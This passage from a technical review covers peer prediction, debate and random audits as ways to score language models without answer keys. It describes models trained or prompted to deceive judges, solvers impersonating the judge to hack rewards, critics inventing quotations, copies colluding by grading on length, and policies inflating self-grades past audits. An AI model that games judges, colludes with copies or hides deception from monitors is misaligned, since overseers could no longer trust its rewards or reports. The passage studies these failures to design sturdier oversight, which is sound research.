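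Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, propose *correlated agreement*, which treats two marks as matching if they occur together more often than chance. For each pair of grades *i* and *j*, the designer looks at the sign of

Δ(*i*, *j*) = P(*i* and *j*) − P(*i*) × P(*j*)

In the example, "fair" from the first grader and "good" from the second occur together 13% of the time, more than the 0.35 × 0.35 = 12.25% expected by chance, so they count as a match. Honest grading now scores 0.22, the same as merging the two grades.

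The method's guarantee allows ties like this one. No strategy earns more than honesty, and strategies that ignore the work earn less, but some that discard detail can earn the same. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) states that such ties cannot occur if no two grades have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations, but "fair" and "good" have the same pattern here.

Shnayder and colleagues found that peer grades from a large online course platform violate the condition that simple subtraction needs, so the problem also occurs in real data. Correlated agreement requires the designer to know which pairs of grades occur together more often than chance. The designer can estimate this from the reports if there are many tasks.

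### Paying for predictions

Another group of methods turns each report into a forecast of someone else's report. Miller and colleagues use a proper scoring rule for this. In the two-grader example, a mark of "good" implies a 76% chance that the other grader also says "good", and a mark of "bad" implies a 50% chance. The designer calculates these forecasts and scores them with the log rule. A grader who sees a fault scores −0.69 on average for reporting it and −0.86 for hiding it, so honest reporting earns a higher score if the other grader is honest.

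But if both graders always say "good", each scores log(0.765) = −0.27 every time, which is higher than the average of −0.59 for honest grading. Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, cite an online experiment in which participants coordinated on the reports that paid best.

Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, from 2004, asks each grader for a mark and for a prediction of how the others will mark. A mark earns a high score if it is more common than the graders predicted. Suppose a thousand graders mark one bad summary, and 800 say "bad". Those 800 expect half of the others to say "bad", and the remaining 200 expect only 24% to. The average prediction is about 45%, below the actual 80%, so "bad" scores well and "good" scores badly. If everyone says "good" and predicts that everyone will, no mark is more common than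 predicted and the score is 0.

Schoenebeck and Yu's mechanism needs only one question and three participants. An *expert* predicts what the *target* will report, once before and once after seeing the *source*'s report. The source's payment is the log score of the second prediction, apart from a term the source can't affect.

An expert who knows the rates in the two-grader example but hasn't read the summary first gives a 68% chance that the target will say "good". The expert raises this to 76% if the source says "good" and lowers it to 50% if the source says "bad". On average, a source who sees a fault improves the expert's log score by 0.07 by reporting the fault and worsens the score by 0.10 by hiding it.

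An honest source improves the score by an average of 0.034 across all summaries. This is the *mutual information* between the two marks, or how much knowing one mark reduces uncertainty about the other. Distorting a mark can't increase its mutual information with anything else, so honest reporting gets the best average score.

Constant praise earns 0 only if the expert knows about it. Suppose the source and the target always say "good", and the expert keeps using forecasts that suit honest graders. Each "good" from the source raises the forecast from 68% to 76%, and the target confirms it. The source earns log(0.765/0.68) = 0.117 every time, more than three times the honest average. The guarantee depends on the expert learning how the participants behave.

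These are the main requirements of each method:

| Method | What participants report | What the designer must know | Minimum size | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miller and colleagues | A grade | All the probabilities behind the grades | One task, three graders | Graders' errors are independent, given the true quality |
| Bayesian truth serum | A grade and a prediction | Nothing | One task, a very large number of graders | Graders share the same beliefs and are interchangeable |
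| Dasgupta and Ghosh | Good or bad | Rough limits on the share of good answers | Three tasks, two graders | Tasks are alike and independent, and graders do no worse than guessing |
| Correlated agreement | A grade on any scale | Which grades go together | Three tasks, two graders | Tasks are alike and independent |
| Schoenebeck and Yu | Two grades and the expert's forecasts | Nothing | One task, three participants | Participants share a prior, and their reports are informative about each other |

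A *prior* here is a participant's belief, before seeing the task, about how everyone's reports are likely to relate.

The assumption that tasks are alike matters because honest answers may score worse when it fails. Schoenebeck and Yu give the example of a reviewer who likes a paper on an unpopular topic. A formula fitted to all papers may predict that the next reviewer will like it too. The first reviewer knows the topic is unpopular and may score higher by misreporting. An expert who reads the paper can take its topic into account.

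### From single grades to whole answers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted the source–target–expert method to score language models' answers directly. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another language model acts as the expert, and the source's answer earns

score = log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

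where Pr is the probability that the expert assigns. If the source's answer raises the probability of the target's answer from 10% to 40%, it earns log 4, or about 1.39. If it lowers the probability to 5%, it earns −0.69.

The method relies on the assumption that well-informed answers are better at predicting other answers, including wrong ones. Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make, while someone who got it wrong is less able to predict the right answer.

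The researchers show the expert three earlier questions with both participants' answers, followed by the new question and the source's answer. They then measure the probability the expert assigns to the target's exact words, so the expert doesn't have to write a prediction. They repeat this without the source's answers and take the difference. Participants take turns as source and target, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of participants. Scoring about 37,000 questions with two participants took 20–80 GPU hours, compared with 10–30 for an ordinary judge.

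### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem in Qiu and colleagues assumes that all participants and experts share the same prior. Honest answering is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average payoff. In the proof, the average score of an honest answer minus that of an altered one is a *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. This divergence can't be negative, so an altered answer never scores higher on average, though it may score the same.

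"Honest" here means that a participant reports what it believes. If every participant believes the same wrong answer, reporting it is honest and earns a good score.

The second theorem drops the shared prior. It assumes that everyone's priors come from the same distribution and don't differ too much. With enough experts and participants, honesty is then nearly an equilibrium, so that with probability 1 − δ no participant can gain more than ε by changing its answers alone. The required number of each is

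16 × (*I* + *L*) / ε × log((*I* + *L*)/ε + |*A*|/δ)

where *I* limits how strongly one participant's answer can predict another's, *L* limits how much the priors differ, and |*A*| is the number of possible answers. For a question with four options, *I* + *L* = 2, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this gives 284 experts and 284 participants. The main experiments used one expert and about four participants. The formula is only a sufficient condition, so the method may work with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

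Both theorems cover the case where one participant changes its answers while the others stay honest. Qiu and colleagues leave collusion to future work. The first theorem also requires experts to understand how participants behave. In the experiments, the expert was frozen and had only three examples per question to learn from.

### Repairing a model trained to deceive

Qiu and colleagues tested whether the score could restore truthfulness. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then collected answers from four copies of the original model, one of which was told to deceive. The questions covered 85 subjects, including maths, law and medicine. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question, then used DPO to train the deceptive model on 120,000 of these pairs.

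This recovered most of the lost accuracy. It worked better than training on an ordinary judge's scores, even when the judge was a 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the result.

A model about a sixtieth of the policy's size could therefore separate most honest answers from deceptive ones. But three of the four copies were honest, so most of the preferred answers probably came from them. The deceptive model may have learned to imitate its earlier self, which is easier than discovering truths that no participant knew. The same training had little effect on the ordinary Llama model.

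Qiu and colleagues take the recovery as evidence that the score withstands optimisation. But the test was fairly mild, because the pairs were fixed in advance and the policy could not search for answers that exploit the expert. The theorems also concern average scores, whereas DPO uses only which answer in each pair scored higher.

### Whether weaker experts resist deception better

Qiu and colleagues told some participants to answer honestly and others to write false but convincing answers, then measured how well peer prediction scores separated the two groups. The separation improved as the participants became larger relative to the expert, whereas an ordinary judge usually becomes less reliable as the models it judges grow stronger. Peer prediction still worked with participants more than 100 times the expert's size, while ordinary judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models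 5–20 times their size.

They explain this with a courtroom analogy, in which the expert is a juror, the target a defendant and the source an informant. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, so the informant makes little difference. A weak juror has to rely on the informant, so honest testimony helps a lot and false testimony hurts a lot. The gap between the scores of honest and deceptive sources therefore widens as the expert gets weaker.

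The trend is uneven across individual models. When the participants were one honest and one deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a 0.5-billion-parameter expert scored the honest copy higher on 80% of questions, and a 7-billion-parameter expert did so on 74%. But a 3-billion-parameter expert from the same family did so on only 44%, so it favoured the deceptive copy.

Detecting deliberate deception also differs from recognising correct answers. In another test, the researchers measured how closely the scores followed correctness for participants with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters:

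| Size of the expert or judge | Correlation with correctness, peer prediction | Correlation with correctness, ordinary judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low. That can explain the small values but not the negative ones. The courtroom analogy doesn't explain the negative values either. It implies that the source's answer will matter less to a strong expert, not that correct answers will score worse. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, training on these scores would tend to reward wrong answers.

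The correlation was stronger when scores and accuracy were averaged by subject, at about 0.50 overall. It was 0.80 for mathematics and 0.82 for biology, but only 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. The paper suggests this is because priors differ less in scientific subjects. Subject averages are less relevant to training, where the score has to separate answers to the same question.

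Designers therefore need to check their choice of expert against ground truth. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the one that performs best. Designers should run this check on the training task itself and include ordinary mistakes as well as deliberate lies. The table suggests that a capable judge may be the better choice when the policy isn't trying to deceive it.

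### When several participants deceive

Peer prediction might favor honest answers mainly because most participants are honest and their answers resemble each other. The score covers the target's exact words, so a source might also benefit from sharing the target's style. Qiu and colleagues tested for both effects by using participants from three model families, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive ones. Smaller experts still separated honest participants from deceptive ones better than larger experts did.

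They also varied the number of deceivers among four copies of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Deceptive participants | Mistral-7B as expert | SmolLM-360M as expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 4 | Honest answers score higher | Honest answers score higher |
| 2 of 4 | Deceptive answers score higher | Honest answers score higher |
| 3 of 4 | Deceptive answers score higher | Mixed results |

With the larger expert, deception scored higher than honesty once half the participants were deceptive, but the smaller expert often still detected it. The researchers also calculated how a participant's score would change if it alone switched between honesty and deception. With the smaller expert, honesty scored higher overall in all three cases, even when most of the other participants were deceptive.

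These deceivers had the same instructions but no way to coordinate, and none had been trained on the score. Policies that train together could settle on shared answers that are easy to predict, and the theorems don't rule this out.

Most of the deception also came from models prompted to deceive. The main exception was a test with MisleadLM, a version of Llama 2 7B that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback. Weaker experts were again better at detecting the deception. This test is more realistic than telling a model to lie, but it covers only one model, and that model's training didn't reward fooling a peer-prediction score.

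### Other ways to train with peer scores

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) applies peer prediction to judges instead of answers. A generator model answers questions, and several discriminator models judge whether the answers are true. The discriminators' rewards come from comparing their judgments with one another, without an answer key. The generator learns to match the majority judgment of the more confident discriminators.

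This separates the problem of getting honest votes from the problem of getting accurate ones, which output agreement treats as one. The peer score gives each discriminator a reason to report its real assessment, but the generator still trains on the majority vote. If three graders from the running example vote honestly and make independent mistakes, the majority accepts a bad summary about 10% of the time. The generator can learn to exploit those mistakes, as Zhou's policy did with its panel of judges.

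*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses the models' answers to train the models. Different models answer in sequence, and the method combines their answers into one, then adjusts the size of each training update according to how well a model's answer and the combined answer predict each other, as measured by the same kind of log ratio as the score above. This improved accuracy on several sets of maths problems without labels or a fixed teacher. The paper leaves tests on held-out questions, larger models and subjects beyond maths to future work, so the gains may not carry over to questions outside the training set.

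## Collusion between graders that share weights or training

The equilibrium guarantee in peer prediction is only that a grader can't expect to score higher by being dishonest while the others stay honest. This is too weak when the graders are copies of one model, because each update to their shared weights changes every copy's strategy at once. Training can therefore move them towards joint behaviour that scores higher than honesty.

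### How copies can abandon honest grading together

In the running example, two honest graders earn an average of 0.115 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's score. Now suppose half the summaries are long and length is unrelated to quality.

If both graders call long summaries "good" and short ones "bad", they always match on the same summary and match half the time on unrelated ones, so their reward is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

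| What the graders do | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Both grade honestly | 0.115 |
| One grades by length, the other honestly | 0 |
| Both grade by length | 0.5 |
| One grades by length on 10% of summaries | 0.104 |
| Both grade by length on the same 10% | 0.160 |

Honest grading is an equilibrium because a grader that switches alone always loses. But graders gain by switching together, even on only a tenth of the summaries. Copies of one model are likely to switch on the same summaries because they process the same text with the same weights.

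Whether training gets there depends on the model's starting habits. Suppose each copy grades by length with probability *q*, chosen independently for each summary, and honestly otherwise. The average score is

0.115 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.5 × *q*²

This falls until *q* reaches about 0.19 and rises after that. A model that starts below 19% tends to drift back to honesty, while one that starts higher tends to drift towards grading everything by length. If the habit affects only one kind of summary that makes up 10% of the total, the threshold for that kind is about 17%. A model that is honest on most summaries could therefore still start to collude on a few.

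When one copy of a model writes answers and another scores them, the reward can rise simply because the judge becomes more lenient. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), training both roles together without safeguards lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by about 19 points over 400 steps.

Agents can also learn to collude from feedback in their prompts, without any change to their weights. In the game that *PROVE* (2026) studies, accepting work without evidence earns the most whenever acceptance has a good outcome more than half the time. The collusion appeared only in late episodes, so a short test could miss it. *PROVE* proposes rewarding agents for following the checking procedure, which makes rejecting unsupported work the best choice no matter how often accepting it would have a good outcome.

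### What strong truthfulness does and doesn't cover

Some peer-prediction methods protect against graders changing strategy together. Shnayder and colleagues call a method *strongly truthful* if two honest graders score higher than any other pair of strategies, except that two graders who swap the labels in the same way can score just as high. Dasgupta and Ghosh's method has this property when each mark is either good or bad.

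The guarantee does not cover grading by length because the theory defines a strategy as a way of turning a grader's impression of quality into a mark. A grader who looks at length instead is using information that the theory leaves out.

Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge this gap and give a condition for closing it. Honest grading is safe if it scores higher than grading on any other feature of the work. Here grading on quality scores 0.115 and grading on length scores 0.5, so the condition fails.

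More accurate graders wouldn't fix this. Even perfect graders would earn only 0.32, because most summaries are good. A feature that both graders always read the same way, and that appears in a share *s* of summaries, earns 2*s*(1 − *s*), which is higher than the original honest score whenever *s* is between about 6% and 94%.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, consider methods that use only the graders' reports and need no advance knowledge of how those reports are related. They prove that for every such method, there is a situation in which honesty is not the best equilibrium for all the graders.

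The proof swaps the names of two features. If the method rewards agreement on feature A at least as much as agreement on feature B, let A be length and B be quality. The method uses only the graders' reports, which don't show which feature the designer wanted. If judging quality also takes effort and reading length takes none, there is always a situation in which every grader does better by using length. For a language model, a penalty on long reasoning could have the same effect as effort.

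### How similar different models' mistakes are

Using a different model as the second grader avoids shared weights, but the two models may still have learned the same habits. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. The study covered models on the public leaderboards HuggingFace (349 models) and Helm (71 models).

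Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even after controlling for company and architecture. Models from different companies may also be the same underlying model. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.

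Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each get 90% of four-option questions right would agree on about 81.3% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is 0.087 ÷ 0.187, or about 0.46. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

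Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models were more similar to each other, and this trend was stronger in models tuned to follow instructions. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

Newer measurements also show high correlations among leading models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions.

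| Source | Models compared | Measure | Result | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues | HuggingFace leaderboard | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 13% by chance |
| Kim and colleagues | Helm leaderboard | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 33% by chance |
| Hossain and colleagues | Frontier judges from different companies | Correlation of judging errors | 0.42 | 0.40 among Gemini models |
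| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | Correlation of forecasting errors | 0.77 | 0.1–0.3 among people |

The forecasting figure probably overstates how alike the models are, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The comparison with people helps, but it comes from other research. The judging result is more relevant to training, and it shows that choosing judges from different companies made almost no difference. The GPT, Claude and Grok judges in the same study were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges by the formula for effective votes.

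Average correlations can also hide failures that all the models share. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 15 models in a frontier group failed on 16 of 480 questions, far more than a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs. The gap remained with only one model per company. With so few shared failures, its exact size is uncertain, but such failures matter because training against a panel would reward them.

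*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that excess agreement between two models rose from 0.056 among 2024 models to 0.178 among 2026 models. The newer group contained more closed and frontier models, so the study can't separate the effect of age from that of model type. Agreement with human readers rose by a similar factor, which suggests that some of the convergence reflects better judgment.

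### What this means for using another company's model

A frozen judge from another company removes the most direct route to collusion, but it may still accept the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without a reference answer. After controlling for accuracy, they found that every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was about 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

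Kim and colleagues simulated judges that used their own answers as the answer key. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. A policy that becomes more accurate than such a judge would therefore lose reward when it is right and the judge is wrong.

A designer should choose a judge by measuring which of the policy's mistakes it catches. This measurement has to continue during training because training can create new shared blind spots, as Zhou's self-play did across three model families. Low correlation between judges' votes isn't enough to show that their majority decisions are reliable. When Hossain and colleagues simulated a group of judges failing together, the correlation between all the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 while their majority decisions got worse.

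### Making it harder for graders to coordinate

Using graders from different model families works best if one grader is frozen and honest. Grading by length then earns the other grader nothing, though it may still learn the frozen grader's mistakes. If both are in training, each gains by switching to grading by length once the other does so on more than about 19% of summaries, even if they share no weights. Qiu and colleagues' tests with several deceivers don't settle this, because none of the deceivers had trained on the peer score.

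Pricing games are a loose analogy for collusion between graders. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had small models from four companies set prices in a simulated market without communicating. Markets run entirely by Claude captured 79% of the extra profit available from acting as a monopoly, and those run entirely by Gemini captured 72%. Mixed markets were no less collusive on average, but those with one model from each company were less collusive. The models learned only from past prices in their prompts, so the result shows that different models can coordinate, but not how often graders would do so in training.

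**Separate information.** Graders can't agree on a feature they see differently. In the length example, suppose a program gives each grader a different extract, so their impressions of length match only some of the time. Grading by length then earns the match rate minus 0.5, so it stops beating honesty when the rate falls below about 61.5%. But if the extracts also leave out evidence of quality, honest graders will agree less too, and grading by length will beat honesty at a lower match rate.

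Removing one feature may not be enough. Gao and colleagues note that graders could turn any shared description into an arbitrary mark, for example by calling a summary "good" if its headline starts with a letter from A to M. Training seems unlikely to produce such a rule unless the model already leans towards it, so the designer should focus on features that affect the model's grades at the start of training.

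**Withholding the other grader's output** prevents copying, but it doesn't stop the length graders, who never needed to see each other's marks. The designer should also shuffle the summaries separately for each grader. If both graders receive the summaries in the same order and alternate between "good" and "bad", they can earn 0.5 without reading any of them. With separate random orders, this strategy earns about 0.

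When two graders are scored on whether they match each other, both gain from a match, so they have a reason to collude. If one grader's gain is the other's loss, their combined reward is fixed and collusion can't raise it. Subtracting the partner's score from each grader's own doesn't achieve this, because both receive the same score and the difference is always zero. A third party has to decide which grader wins, as the judge does in debate.

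### Debate training against an AI judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate at Google DeepMind on competition-style maths problems. A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both the solver, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A frozen, weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was *r*, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − *r*.

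In the baseline, the same judge scored the solution without a critic. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less related to the truth. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, doing so in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all of them by 60%.

With debate, the solver didn't develop these habits, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the higher peak itself because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop the baseline run.

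The critic had to train along with the solver. In preliminary runs, frozen critics did no better than the baseline, and sometimes did worse. Training with debate was also slower, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and only half of each batch trained the solver.

Several problems remained:

- The critic could exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote long critiques and won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers limited critiques to at most 150 words, which may also have prevented it from explaining subtle errors.
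- The critic ignored instructions to be fair. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned the same nitpicking as a critic told to attack.
- A weaker judge was easier to fool. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply restored much of the lost accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues also cite a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, in which debate improved accuracy but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with false criticisms. That study used easier problems and a policy with restricted reasoning, which may explain the difference. Neither result shows how debate would work on tasks such as summarization, where a judge has no definite answer to check.

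### Whether debaters with shared weights can collude

Suppose the critic starts conceding wrong answers, which raises the solver's average reward from 0.6 to 0.9. The critic's reward falls from 0.4 to 0.1, because the two rewards always total 1. Training on the critic's turns therefore discourages conceding, even though the critic and solver share weights. Under a peer score, by contrast, if both copies switched to grading by length, training on either copy's grades would reinforce the switch.

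The experiment fits this reasoning in that the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. Kenton and colleagues also paired each debater with opponents from slightly earlier and later in training and found no clear cycles in who won. This check is useful because both debaters can change while the win rate between their current versions stays steady.

Fixing the debaters' total reward removes the reward for helping the other debater, but it doesn't make either of them honest. If both learn to bluff, their rewards still add up to 1, so the developer has to measure the judge's accuracy separately.

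In the closest test of collusion, Kenton and colleagues told both debaters to mislead a weakened judge, the solver by giving wrong answers and the critic by arguing for the wrong verdict. Training overrode the solver's instruction, and accuracy reached roughly the same peak as in ordinary debate. But the critic kept inventing errors, and the judge became less reliable. They call this a mild test because the model was only prompted to mislead and had no learned goal of its own.

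A model with such a goal might accept a lower reward to achieve it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that debaters who are already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. They expect debate training to discourage collusion only if it starts before the model has a reason to collude.

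## Setting the rate and penalty of random audits

Developers who use debate or peer scores still need some ground truth to find out whether graders are colluding. They can also use it to discourage grade inflation directly. In a *random audit*, the developer checks a randomly chosen share of grades against ground truth and uses the results to adjust the policy's reward.

### How often to check

Suppose a policy writes a summary worth 0.6 and grades it 1.0, and the grade is the reward. Inflating the grade gains *g* = 0.4 if no audit catches it, and costs *F*, compared with honest grading, if one does. Audits happen at rate *p* and detect inflation at rate *d*, so the policy gets away with it with probability 1 − *pd*. Honesty pays at least as well when *pd* × *F* is at least (1 − *pd*) × *g*, which rearranges to

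*p* × *d* ≥ *g* ÷ (*g* + *F*)

| Gain from inflating | Cost if caught | Inflated grades an audit detects | Share of grades to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 1 | all | 29% |
| 0.4 | 1 | half | 57% |
| 0.4 | 1 | a quarter | impossible (114%) |
| 0.4 | 3 | all | 12% |
| 0.4 | 3 | half | 24% |

With a fixed penalty of 1 and perfect detection, deterring an exaggeration of 0.1 requires an audit rate of 9%, while deterring one of 0.8 requires 44%. The designer can set the rate for the largest possible gain or make the penalty proportional to the exaggeration. If the penalty is *k* points for each point of exaggeration, the required rate is 1/(1 + *k*) for an exaggeration of any size, or 10% when *k* is 9.

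Harsher penalties can make a policy undergrade its work when it is unsure of the true mark. Suppose an unaudited answer earns the grade the policy gives it, while an audited answer earns its true mark minus *k* times any exaggeration. If the audit rate is *p*, the policy gains from raising its grade until the chance that the grade is too high reaches (1 − *p*)/(*pk*). With a 10% audit rate and *k* = 18, it does best by stating the median of the marks it thinks possible. If *k* rises to 90, it does best by choosing a grade that has only a 10% chance of being too high.

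### What the economics of auditing adds

The basic condition comes from Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, 2026). In the simplest version, only the expected fine matters, so checking 2% of cases with a fine of 50 deters as well as checking 20% with a fine of 5. Since checks cost money and fines don't, this favours rare audits with large fines.

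In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) later studied which reports to check under contracts where only one person knows an outcome unless someone pays to verify it. It makes sense to check claims that benefit the person making them, such as a borrower's claim to be unable to repay. For self-grades, those are the high grades. With a fixed penalty of 1 and perfect detection, a grade of 0.2 can be inflated by at most 0.2 and needs checking 17% of the time, while a grade of 1.0 needs checking 50%.

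An audit budget can also limit the number of checks. In *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024) consider an allocator who can check only some of the people requesting a share of a good. Their best scheme uses targeted random audits and also changes how much people receive.

Economists studying taxes and insurance found that it is generally best to audit some reports at random and reward people whose audited reports prove true. A bonus *B* for passing an audit works like a larger penalty, and the condition becomes *p* × *d* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *F* + *B*). The bonus helps when rewards are limited. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, a model whose summary is worth 0.6 can lose at most 0.6, and deterring a false top grade takes an audit rate of 40%. A reward of 1 for an honest grade that passes an audit lowers this to 29%. For a summary worth 0.1, the same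 reward lowers the rate from 90% to 47%.

*Inspection games* add an auditor who also responds to incentives. Agarwal and colleagues analyse one between a solver and an auditor. At equilibrium, the auditor checks just often enough to make the solver indifferent between honesty and cheating, and the solver cheats just often enough to make checking worthwhile.

Suppose the auditor gains 1 for catching a cheat, loses 0.2 for each audit, and loses another 0.2 if the audited work is honest. The equilibrium share of honest answers is (1 − 0.2)/(1 + 0.2), or 67%. Raising the solver's penalty from 1 to 3 lowers the audit rate from 29% to 12% but leaves the honest share at 67%, because a harsher penalty reduces the need for audits. Reducing the auditor's loss per audit increases the honest share.

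This equilibrium generally isn't stable under learning, so the two models may keep adjusting to each other without settling. Agarwal and colleagues address this by changing the rewards during training. In their test, a 7-billion-parameter model's rate of wrong code submissions fell from 62% to 29%, while the rate stayed near 60% under fixed rewards. However, they ran each method only once, and the model declined to answer much more often on a separate benchmark. A simpler solution is to fix the audit rate in advance and not train the auditor.

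### Where a trained policy differs from a rational offender

Becker assumes an offender who knows the odds and calculates whether to offend, but a policy learns only from the rewards it receives. With plain REINFORCE, the average update follows the gradient of the average reward, so the condition still gives the average direction of training, although individual updates can be far from that average.

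Suppose each training step has 256 grades, 26 of them inflated, and audits check 2% of all grades. In about 59% of steps, the audits miss every inflated grade, and the update makes inflation more likely. If each inflated grade gains 0.4, the penalty must be at least 19.6 to make up for this in the remaining steps. Training code that limits the size of rewards or updates will reduce a penalty that large. At an audit rate of 20%, fewer than 1% of steps miss every inflated grade, and a penalty of 1.6 is enough.

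GRPO also limits the effect of a penalty because it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that as the penalty on one caught answer grows, that answer's multiplier levels off. In a group of eight, it approaches −2.5, and every other answer gets about +0.35, including any inflated ones the audit missed.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards creates a minimum audit rate that no penalty can lower. In a group with four honest grades of 0.6 and four inflated grades of 1.0, where each grade is audited independently, GRPO still favours inflation on average if audits check less than about 25% of grades, even with an enormous penalty. This figure comes from averaging the inflated answers' multipliers over all possible audit results. Without the division, a penalty of 30 would work at a rate of 1.3%.

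### Paying the true score on average

A developer can also remove the incentive to inflate without choosing a penalty. An unaudited answer earns its self-grade *s*. An audited answer with a true score of *t* earns

*s* + (*t* − *s*) ÷ *p*

Since audits happen with probability *p*, the average reward is *s* + *p* × (*t* − *s*)/*p* = *t*, and the self-grade *s* cancels. For the summary worth 0.6 with a self-grade of 1.0, audited 10% of the time, the reward is 1.0 without an audit and −3.0 with one. The average is 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.6.

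The correction is equivalent to a penalty at which inflation breaks even. An inflated grade earns 0.4 more than an honest one if it isn't audited and 3.6 less if it is, so the break-even audit rate is 0.4/(0.4 + 3.6), or 10%, which is the rate used. The policy therefore gains nothing by inflating its grades or by grading accurately. Adding a proper scoring rule to the audited grades would reward accuracy.

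*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same formula to estimate agent performance, with a statistical prediction in place of the self-grade. The estimate is right on average even if the prediction is poor, as long as the evaluator fixes the audit probabilities in advance and draws the audits independently.

The drawback is noise. The correction adds a variance of

(1/*p* − 1) × (*t* − *s*)²

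to the reward, which is 9 × 0.16 = 1.44 for an error of 0.4 at an audit rate of 10%. That is a standard deviation of 1.2, on a scale where true scores run from 0 to 1. An error of 0.1 would add only 0.09.

A designer can replace *s* in the formula with any guess made before the audit, including a constant. If true scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, using their average as the guess adds variance of about 9 × 0.0625 = 0.56, much less than self-grades that are off by 0.4 would add. Self-grades are worth using here only if their average squared error is smaller than the variance of the true scores.

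Dividing by the group's standard deviation breaks the cancellation. Li and colleagues give an example with four cheating answers and four failed ones, where the correction also includes a penalty. The average push on cheating is −0.468 when every cheating answer is audited and +0.468 when none are. Correcting individual rewards at an audit rate of 28% should reproduce the full-audit result, but after the division the push is +0.016 instead of −0.468. The designer can either drop the division or divide first and then apply the correction to the multipliers of a whole audited group.

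### Whether peer prediction can replace some of the checks

Gao and colleagues found that giving a constant reward for every unaudited grade can require fewer audits than scoring those grades with peer prediction. In training, a constant reward means that unaudited grades have no effect on average.

Under the plain scheme, honest work is each grader's best choice, whatever the others do, when

*p* × (audit score for honest grading − audit score for grading by a cheap feature) ≥ cost of effort

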